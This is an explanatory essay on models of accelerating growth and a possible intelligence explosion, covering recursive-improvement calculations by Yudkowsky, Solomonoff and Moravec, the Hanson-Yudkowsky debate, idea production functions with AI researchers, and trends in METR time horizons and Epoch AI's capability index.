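Each of the three curves fits a different part of the record. World population growth was roughly hyperbolic until about 1960. During that period, a larger population meant more inventors, and better technology supported more people. American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, which looks exponential. US TFP growth since the 1930s has been closer to linear. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that falling birth rates can explain both the long acceleration and the steadier growth that followed.

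The evidence that US incomes grow exponentially is weaker than it appears on a log chart. Philippon fitted a single exponential curve to US income per person since 1890, which missed the latest figure by about $8,000, or 13%. A quadratic curve, whose yearly gains rise by a constant amount, fitted slightly better.

At today's low growth rates, choosing the wrong curve matters little for decades. If TFP is now growing by 1% a year, in fifty years it would be 1.50 times its current level on the additive model and 1.64 times on the exponential one. It would be 1.79 times its current level if its growth rate instead rose with its level as strongly as Roodman estimates for world output.

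A constant growth rate is therefore a reasonable assumption for a decade or two of ordinary growth, but history doesn't support it as a law. The assumption is least reliable when the link between technology and the number of researchers changes, as happened when birth rates fell. Philippon and Roodman extrapolate very different curves, but both treat AI as a possible exception to the recent pattern. Philippon finds exponential growth in services almost impossible to imagine "short of a true AI revolution", and Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another great acceleration.

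## Models in which computers do the research

In most growth models the researchers are people, and better technology doesn't make them think faster. If computers did the research, each improvement in computers would speed up the work on the next one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a simple calculation of the effect in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Suppose that computers double in speed every 18 months while humans design them, and that the designers then become programs running on their own computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The designers now think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months' work in 9 months, and the 18 months' work after that in 4.5. The doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 36 months.

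Yudkowsky calls this extrapolation naive and doesn't believe the date it gives. He uses it to argue that the usual extrapolation of Moore's Law, in which computing power keeps doubling every 18 months whether humans or computers do the design work, is just as naive.

### Calendar time and researchers' time

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) explains that computer speed could be exponential in calendar time or in the time that researchers experience while they work. Both extrapolations fit the past equally well, because a human engineer experiences one month of work per calendar month. Their predictions differ only when researchers speed up.

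Let s be the speed of computers relative to today's, and y the months of work that researchers have experienced. If speed is exponential in researchers' time, then

s = e^(k × y),

where k is 0.693 divided by 18, or about 0.039. Researchers who run on these computers experience s months of work per calendar month. Speed therefore grows at k × s a month, and

ds/dt = k × s × s.

This is the idea production function with a difficulty parameter, beta, of 0 and a duplication parameter, lambda, of 1. It differs from Romer's equation only in that s is now the research effort as well as the technology, which makes growth hyperbolic instead of exponential. s reaches infinity after 1/k months, or about 26. That is sooner than 36 because the researchers now benefit from every small improvement immediately, instead of waiting for a full doubling.

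The naive calculation therefore assumes constant returns, measured in researchers' time. Every 18 months of their work yields another doubling, however advanced the computers already are. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used calendar time instead. Yudkowsky recalls a chart in which Kurzweil extended Moore's Law in a straight line past the date when $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. The chart kept the pace of engineering the same even after machines became far more capable than any engineer.

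The conversion from researchers' time to calendar time works for any curve, including one with setbacks. Suppose chip progress would stall for ten years with human engineers. Engineers running at 100 times human speed would also need ten years of their own time to get past the obstacle, but this would take only about five calendar weeks. This holds only if everything else the engineers need speeds up too. *Sustained Strong Recursion* assumes robots with equally fast hands and sensors, and acknowledges that these would limit the rate of progress if they were slower.

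Computers have helped to design chips for decades without causing an explosion. Yudkowsky guesses that the doubling time would have been about 19 months instead of 18 if Intel's engineers in 2008 had been limited to computers from 1998, and about 17 months if they had been given computers from 2018. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would have linked many old machines together. He had no inside knowledge of chip design, so the figures are only illustrative. But he is right to distinguish between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them. Engineers who ran on chips would work 64 times as fast on chips from six doublings ahead.

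### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI research, had published a model of this kind decades earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years with the existing community of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, it would halve every two years. His model has two equations:

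yearly increase in c = R × x

growth rate of x = 0.173 × c.

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that an R of 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price. The constant 0.173 is 0.693 divided by 4, which makes the halving time four years when c is 1.

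The second equation is again the constant-returns assumption. The model reaches infinity after about four and a half years if R is 1, after 11 years if it is 0.1, and after just over 21 years if it is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the process take less than five times as long, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper in the meantime.

Solomonoff guessed that a machine with the computing power of a human brain would cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand of them, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion then but only $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from that point gives an R of 0.1, and the model then reaches infinity after 11 years.

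He didn't take the infinity literally either, writing that in science an infinity usually means the equations stop being valid as it approaches. He thought the weakest part of his model was the steady fall in the cost of computing, which had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. Several more were in sight, but beyond those he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He still expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

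Solomonoff's model depends on constant returns, but the roboticist Hans Moravec showed in 1999 and 2003 that computer speed can reach infinity in a finite time even with much weaker returns. Ord (2026) describes the result in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose that each generation of computers takes the same amount of researchers' time to design, and that the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. The design times, as multiples of the first, are then 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to only 1.64. Speed therefore reaches infinity in a finite time, even though improvement is far slower than exponential in researchers' time.

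If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which has no limit. Computers become a thousand times as fast after about 7.5 times the length of the first generation, and a million times as fast after about 14, so speed grows roughly exponentially in calendar time. Kurzweil's straight line, which continues Moore's Law at its old pace, therefore implicitly assumes that if researchers run on the chips, their progress per year of their own work will drop from exponential to linear.

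### Whether a trend survives a change in its cause

Yudkowsky says he put this problem to Kurzweil in person around 2001. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would be what kept Moore's Law going, and seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as the machines' ability to solve problems. Yudkowsky is the only source for this exchange, and he warns against treating an improvised answer as Kurzweil's settled view.

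Technologies do get harder to improve, but for difficulty to cancel the machines' growing ability exactly, each doubling of chip technology would have to double the research needed for the next step. If this had been true in the past, research effort would have had to grow as fast as the transistor count, about 3.4 million-fold between 1971 and 2014. It grew about 18-fold. Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison, and credits Carl Shulman with the observation that Intel does not employ 343 million people. For the two to cancel in future, difficulty would have to start rising much faster just as AI took over the research. That could happen if chips reached a physical limit at about the same time, but Yudkowsky considers such a coincidence unsupported.

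His more general argument comes from economics. Before the 1970s, while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation, higher inflation went together with lower unemployment, a relation known as the Phillips curve. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect it, and the curve shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that forecasters can't use a past correlation to predict the effect of a new policy if the correlation depends on the old policy. They need a model of the behaviour that produced it. Yudkowsky applies this argument, known as the Lucas critique, to Moore's Law, because all the data come from a period when human brains did the engineering and ran at a constant speed.

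The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with much of this in a 2008 blog debate, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He prefers what psychologists call the outside view, which predicts an event from the record of similar events and ignores the details that seem to make it special. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining each step. Hanson compares the next transition to the arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which started a faster era of growth. If it resembled these, it would take a few years at most, and the world economy would then have a doubling time of a week to a month.

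Hanson did not expect growth to continue at its old rate. He and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact. They disagreed most over whether a single AI might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and estimated that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson's main complaint was that Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own that nobody had tested. New theories are easy to invent, he argued, so economists should check them on familiar cases before applying them to a distant future. One of his cases was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart meant to use each set of tools to build a better one. But the tools didn't make his team radically productive, even at improving tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation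 was that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak because each improvement sped up the team too little to sustain further improvement. He also argued that the outside view works well for events that closely resemble past ones, such as this year's shopping, but that people who apply it to AI choose different comparisons. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and an online commenter chose prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky thought that Hanson's range of doubling times was more precise than anyone's knowledge could justify. Hanson put the chance that his sequence of eras wouldn't continue at between a quarter and a half.

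The Lucas critique is convincing when applied to Moore's Law. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think a million times as fast as humans, and so do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. They would be unlikely to still need 18 months to produce the next generation of computers. But the critique gives no estimate of how much faster they would produce it, and Yudkowsky claimed only that progress ought to speed up. Anyone who wants an estimate can reasonably demand tested concepts, as Hanson does. The idea production function partly satisfies both Yudkowsky and Hanson, because it treats research effort as a cause of progress and economists had already estimated it from human research.

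### The case for ordinary exponential growth

Some computer scientists doubt that machine intelligence would grow faster than exponentially. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, Ed Felten argues that virtually nothing in nature or society grows that fast, which leaves exponential growth as the obvious hypothesis. Exponential growth need not be explosive, since a savings account that pays 1% interest also grows exponentially.

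The historical claim is wrong. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in a comment that over the long run almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially, as world population did until about 1960. He agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but thought the important question was how high they could go first.

Felten makes a stronger argument in a follow-up post for Princeton CITP. The ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency both improved exponentially. If designing intelligent machines is like playing chess, exponentially more intelligence will give only linear improvements in design. In Felten's version, intelligence improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its level. A machine a million times as intelligent as today's would add to its intelligence only twice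 as fast as one a thousand times as intelligent, and growth would be barely faster than linear.

The chess evidence depends on the unit of measurement, however. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points higher has about ten times the odds of winning, whatever the two ratings are. Ord notes that this makes Elo a logarithmic scale, so a program whose rating rises in a straight line is improving exponentially when measured by its odds against a fixed opponent. The feedback depends on how much faster the program would do research, which neither scale measures. Felten leaves the question open, but concludes that whoever predicts an intelligence explosion has to show that the returns are high enough.

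### Adding diminishing returns

Recent models set that condition precisely by putting AI labour into the idea production function. Assume that AI systems do all the research. The research effort, S, is then

S = C × A,

where C is the computing power used to run AI researchers and A is the efficiency of their software, meaning the amount of research they do per unit of computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, show how large S could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. If a day's work by one researcher takes about 500,000 tokens, this is equivalent to 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. If software efficiency doubled, the same chips would supply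 40 million.

In the idea production function, the growth rate of A is delta × S^lambda / A^beta. Replacing S with C × A gives

growth rate of A = delta × C^lambda × A^(lambda − beta).

A doubling of efficiency now has two effects. It doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^lambda, and it makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^beta. If the stock of computing power is fixed, growth accelerates when lambda is greater than beta (the returns ratio, r, is above one), stays steady when they are equal (r is one), and slows down when lambda is smaller (r is below one).

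The table shows the first five years for a technology that initially doubles every year, with lambda equal to 1 and a fixed stock of computing power.

| Beta | Returns ratio r | Improvement after five years | Doubling time at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | infinite after 17 months | – |
| 0.5 | 2 | infinite after 35 months | – |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 370-fold | 3.7 months |
| 1 | 1 | 32-fold | 12 months |
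| 1.25 | 0.8 | 12-fold | 22 months |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5-fold | 54 months |

Steady exponential growth requires a beta of exactly 0 with a fixed human staff, but a beta equal to lambda with AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. The constant-returns assumption is therefore no longer a cautious extrapolation of a trend, and in the first row of the table it gives the fastest explosion. Moravec's two cases fit the same pattern, since a speed-up that is linear in researchers' time corresponds to an r of one and a quadratic speed-up to an r of two.

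The returns ratio of about 5 measured for chips is well above the threshold. If a fixed number of chip designers ran on their own chips, and their speed rose in proportion to the transistor count, the equation would reach infinity in 3.6 years from a starting growth rate of 35% a year. With constant returns, it would take 2.9 years. The diminishing returns in the chip record are thus far too weak to keep growth on Kurzweil's straight line. But if the designers' speed rose only with the cube root of the transistor count, reaching infinity would take about 21 years.

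An r below one does not make the feedback unimportant. Suppose that computing power grows by 20% a year and r is 0.8. In the long run, technology grows at r times the growth rate of research effort. If only the computing power added to research effort, software efficiency would grow by 16% a year. But AI labour grows with efficiency as well as with computing power, and the long-run rate becomes

20% × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 80% a year.

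Growth is then five times as fast, but it doesn't keep accelerating, and it would fade if the supply of chips stopped growing.

The equation S = C × A also represents all progress as an increase in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues consider better software that instead makes each AI system more capable. To use the same equation, they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ord thinks the model describes an explosion in labour rather than in intelligence, and probably understates what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

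Yudkowsky and Solomonoff give reasons to expect such a difference. Yudkowsky argues that ten people working for ten years achieve more than a hundred people working for one year, and that no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual output. Solomonoff adds in an afterthought that a machine with n times the capacity would do far more than n times as much science, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while human scientists must put theirs into words. Extra copies of an AI system may have a lambda below one because they may duplicate one another's work, while lambda could be higher for faster or larger minds.

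### How quickly growth accelerates

The returns ratio determines whether growth accelerates, but the pace of the acceleration depends on the difference between lambda and beta. Chan and colleagues work through an example with a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double

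log₂(10) / 0.39 ≈ 8.5 times.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace at which software alone has recently been improving, this takes about 17 months. By then, progress that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks.

In this model the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before infinity, so it has risen tenfold once 90% of the initial time has passed. The example therefore reaches infinity after 19 months, two months after the tenfold acceleration. Chan and colleagues say that physical and computational limits must eventually push r below one. Whether growth speeds up tenfold before then depends on how much software can still improve. The table gives the improvement required for each value of the difference, again assuming that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

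| Lambda minus beta | Doublings before growth is ten times as fast | Total improvement in efficiency | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 18-fold | 10 months |
| 0.39 | 8.5 | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 0.2 | 17 | 100,000-fold | 31 months |
| 0.1 | 33 | 10 billion-fold | 60 months |

If r is only slightly above the threshold of one, software would have to become billions of times as efficient before growth was ten times as fast, and its efficiency might reach a limit long before that. An r slightly above one is therefore not strong evidence for an explosion.

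The lambda of 1.40 in the example is unusually high, since economists normally assume it is at most 1. If the returns ratio stays the same but lambda is 1, beta is 0.72 and the difference between lambda and beta shrinks to 0.28. A tenfold acceleration then takes about 12 doublings and nearly two years instead of 17 months.

### Acceleration without infinity

Ord writes the same model as

dA/dt = k × A^r,

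where r is 1 + lambda − beta. This is a different quantity from the returns ratio, lambda divided by beta, although both are one when growth is steady. With a lambda of 1 and a beta of 0.2, Ord's r is 1.8 and the returns ratio is 5. In Chan and colleagues' example both happen to be about 1.39, because beta is close to one.

In this equation, any growth that keeps accelerating reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of a power of A, and is not a general property of accelerating growth. If instead

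dA/dt = A × log(A),

the growth rate is log(A), which rises in proportion to the number of doublings so far. The time per doubling then falls roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. As in Moravec's linear case, these times add up to more than any finite number, so A never becomes infinite. It grows as an exponential of an exponential. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, by contrast, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and infinitely many of them fit into 19 months.

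Ord suggests that the logarithm could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew. He found that Kurzweil had already preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge, on the grounds that a finite world could hardly contain infinite knowledge. According to *singularity as phase transition* (2011), Kurzweil also derived hyperbolic growth in an appendix to his 2005 book, but dismissed it for the same reason. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he used "singularity" as a comparison with the edge of a black hole, which is difficult to see past, and did not mean a point of infinity. His considered view was between the straight line on his chart and Yudkowsky's 36 months.

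Rising growth rates therefore don't imply that a technology will become infinite at some date. If it grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continues, it grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. However, Ord considers this particular equation a narrow possibility, because duplication or rising difficulty could easily eliminate a slight logarithmic advantage. More generally, he doubts the infinities because research takes time.

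### The length of a research cycle

In the equations, every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, AI developers have to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help to build its successor. Ord calls this delay the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, progress cannot become infinite in a finite time, because only a finite number of cycles can occur and each produces a finite gain, however large.

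If a technology's level, A, starts at 1 and improves at a yearly rate of A² with continuous feedback, A becomes infinite after one year. If each cycle instead takes a year and adds A² at the end, A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and more than 3 million after five. This is still much faster than exponential growth, but A is always finite.

Ord proves that a model with separate cycles reaches infinity only if two conditions hold. Technology must improve without limit over an endless series of cycles, and the cycles must shorten so quickly that their total length is finite. Larger gains per cycle can't make up for cycles that shorten too slowly, but if the cycles shorten quickly enough, even a constant gain per cycle is enough. Yudkowsky's series of 18, 9 and 4.5 months satisfies both conditions.

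Suppose, however, that a new generation of chips always takes at least six months, because someone has to build the factory equipment. The first three doublings then take 18, 9 and 6 months. After 33 months computers are eight times as fast, and from then on their speed doubles every six months. This is exponential growth at three times the original rate, so speed remains finite at 36 months.

The first nuclear reactor shows how much the generation time matters. Yudkowsky writes that each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and that the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. Without that delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same multiplication.

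AI research contains cycles of very different lengths. In Ord's examples, revising the software that organises an AI system's work takes seconds, training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. The fastest cycles are likely to run out of gains first, because each changes only a small part of the system.

Training is an obvious bottleneck in Chan and colleagues' example, since they report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. In their model, efficiency doubles three and a half times, an 11-fold gain, in the last three months before growth becomes ten times as fast. If every improvement had to wait for a training run that long, none could contribute to the next within those three months. Developers might get around this by repeatedly improving a model after its initial training, or by making training itself faster, but Chan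 and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much either method can achieve.

If the generation time does reach a minimum, Ord expects growth to go through several phases. It is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as the technology approaches its limits. For example, if each cycle improves efficiency by 50% and its length falls from six months to one month, growth rises from 2.25-fold to about 130-fold a year. This again assumes constant returns per cycle. If improvements get harder to find, the middle phases will be slower and shorter.

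Whether growth is heading for infinity also matters less in practice than the attention it receives would suggest. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, and Ord thinks this alone could be dangerous. Nobody could establish from a few years of data that growth was heading for infinity, because that depends on returns at levels of technology nobody has reached. Returns above the threshold today are evidence of acceleration now, but they may fall later. If they are near the threshold, a small error in measuring them can reverse the forecast.

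## AI capability trends measured against time

Like Moore's Law, the best-known evidence on the speed of AI progress tracks capability over time and leaves out the research behind it. The most famous example is a chart from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It plots the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete against the systems' release dates, and shows exponential growth since 2019. But AI companies' computing power, spending and staff have also grown exponentially, so the chart is as ambiguous as the record of transistor counts.

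### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, which range from looking up a fact to solving machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the human time for each task. It runs an AI system on each task about six times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

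A simplified version assumes that the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. Then

chance of success = h / (h + t),

where h is the time horizon and t is the human time. A system with a horizon of two hours completes 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and the AI system itself usually works several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed at another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

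METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The measured growth rate depends on the choice of tasks. With the old task suite, models' estimated time horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the estimated growth faster.

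Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the line on a log chart without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

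METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions, need little background knowledge and can be scored automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse when a task required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Choosing what to test is a large part of research, so this result matters for forecasts in which AI systems take over researchers' work.

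### Training compute and a combined index

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that training compute for the most advanced models grows four- to fivefold a year. Globaia, whose charts use Epoch AI's data up to mid-2026, gives fivefold, which means a doubling about every five months. That is much faster than Moore's Law, but better chips account for only a small part of the growth. If performance per dollar improves by about 50% a year, the remaining factor of roughly three must come from larger budgets and longer training runs.

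Training compute is an input, so it doesn't show what models can do. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index measures capability by combining results from more than fifty benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. It estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so two models can be compared even if they were evaluated on different tests.

The index has risen along a straight line instead of an exponential curve. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Growth may have sped up again since. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and by mid-2026 the best score was 174. If both scores come from comparable versions of the index, the best score rose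 about 20 points in well under a year.

The figures before 2023 are very uncertain, and the acceleration in 2024 may not apply to all kinds of work. Epoch AI looked for this acceleration in four measures and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in these fields automatically, so they can easily train models by rewarding correct ones.

### Why the scale decides the shape

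The same progress can appear as a straight line on Epoch AI's index and an exponential curve on METR's time-horizon chart. If the index rises by 14 points a year and time horizons double every 131 days, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 5 index points. Neither scale is the correct one, and new ideas likewise have no natural unit of measurement.

Human time at least has a unit people understand, but equal multiples of it aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and let the data determine how difficulty for an AI system rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

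GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was about 4 minutes, so some of the growth since then took place on this easy stretch, and the doubling time since 2023 may exaggerate how much the models improved early in that period. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but this doesn't imply that the ability to do research has also grown exponentially, which the feedback models require.

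### Scores with a ceiling

Many benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Such a score can't keep growing exponentially, because it can't exceed 100%. It can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. The table applies the simplified formula above to a test on which every task takes a person one hour, and assumes the time horizon doubles every four months.

| Month | Time horizon | Score | Gain since previous row |
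|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 20% | – |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 33% | 13 points |
| 8 | 1 hour | 50% | 17 points |
| 12 | 2 hours | 67% | 17 points |
| 16 | 4 hours | 80% | 13 points |
| 20 | 8 hours | 89% | 9 points |
| 24 | 16 hours | 94% | 5 points |
| 28 | 32 hours | 97% | 3 points |

The horizon grows at a constant rate, but the gains in the score shrink from 17 points to 3. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrongly infers diminishing returns on research from a similar decline on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Yearly gains on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose, but they would have shrunk near the top of the scale even if returns had been constant.

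Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but a suite of tasks can measure them only up to a point, and models reached that point in METR's suite in 2026. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. The model failed too few tasks to show clearly where its abilities ended, so METR's estimate of its horizon, about 12 hours, had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, horizons would take about 16 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. By May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

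### How much of the trend comes from compute

As with the two imaginary chip firms, METR's chart alone doesn't show what produced the trend. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and compute has grown much faster. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tried to explain the time-horizon trend by the growth of compute.

In their model, a larger training run raises the time horizon directly, and better algorithms raise it by making each unit of compute more effective. They estimated the size of this effect from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same and only the amount of training differs. Each 1% increase in compute went with a horizon about 0.45% longer, so

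growth of horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency).

By this equation, algorithmic efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, so larger training runs directly account for slightly more than half of the trend. But the 95% interval for algorithmic progress is about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, and the direct share of compute could be from about 30% to 70%.

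Algorithmic progress also depends on compute in this model, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Experimental compute is the only research input in the model's idea production function, so in the long run algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to it. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, and halving compute growth halves time horizon growth. In a version that also counts human researchers, time horizon growth falls by about 45%.

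Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. A system with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task would arrive in 2029 on the old trend and in 2033 with the slowdown. For an 80% chance of success, the delay is seven years, because more of the required doublings fall after the slowdown. The delays get longer if larger training runs also have diminishing effects on the horizon, and there are some signs of this in the data.

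The forecast is a useful warning against extrapolating the trend past the point where its inputs slow down, but strict proportionality between horizon growth and compute growth already looks doubtful. Horizons have doubled much faster since 2023 than before, while estimates of growth in training compute have barely changed. New training methods are a likely reason. The model also assumes that AI systems' own research labour makes no difference, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. If such labour matters, a slowdown in compute would delay progress less than the model predicts.

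### Forecasts that extend the line

METR's long-run trend has proved too slow. On the enlarged suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of one hour. The long-run doubling time of 196 days would have raised the horizon to 3.6 hours a year later, and a doubling time of 131 days would have raised it to 6.9 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval is above 3.6 hours. The one-hour starting figure is also uncertain, but the 131-day trend clearly came closer.

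In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, which she had adjusted upwards in case progress had sped up. By March she considered this forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Starting from 12 hours in February, even the slow trend would reach about 36 hours by December.

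### Forecasts that bend it down

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit an S-curve better than an exponential. Their fitted curve is steepest on 6 June 2025, after which progress slows. Its mean squared error is about a twelfth of that of METR's exponential.

The comparison again depends on the scale. Ge and colleagues measured errors in units of time, while METR measures them in logarithms. In units of time, missing a two-hour horizon by 10% counts far more than missing a two-minute horizon by half, so the last few models largely determine Ge and colleagues' curve. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and present their curve as a plausible alternative to METR's, without claiming that progress will stop.

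This simple S-curve failed almost at once. An S-curve of this kind is steepest at half its maximum height. Placing that point in mid-2025, when the longest time horizons were a little under two hours, implies a ceiling of between three and four hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that exceeded this ceiling.

The paper's second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language models and one for reasoning. It predicts a plateau unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives. The same argument describes Moore's Law as a series of S-curves. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so most of the data so far can't distinguish between them. The November update shows no sign of a plateau, but it came only four months after the point where the two forecasts separate.

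### Forecasts that bend it up

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. This pace looked too fast at first. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario's curve projected that models would complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 managed 25-minute tasks at that rate in August. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that the 50% horizon might already be eight hours by August, but it was just over two.

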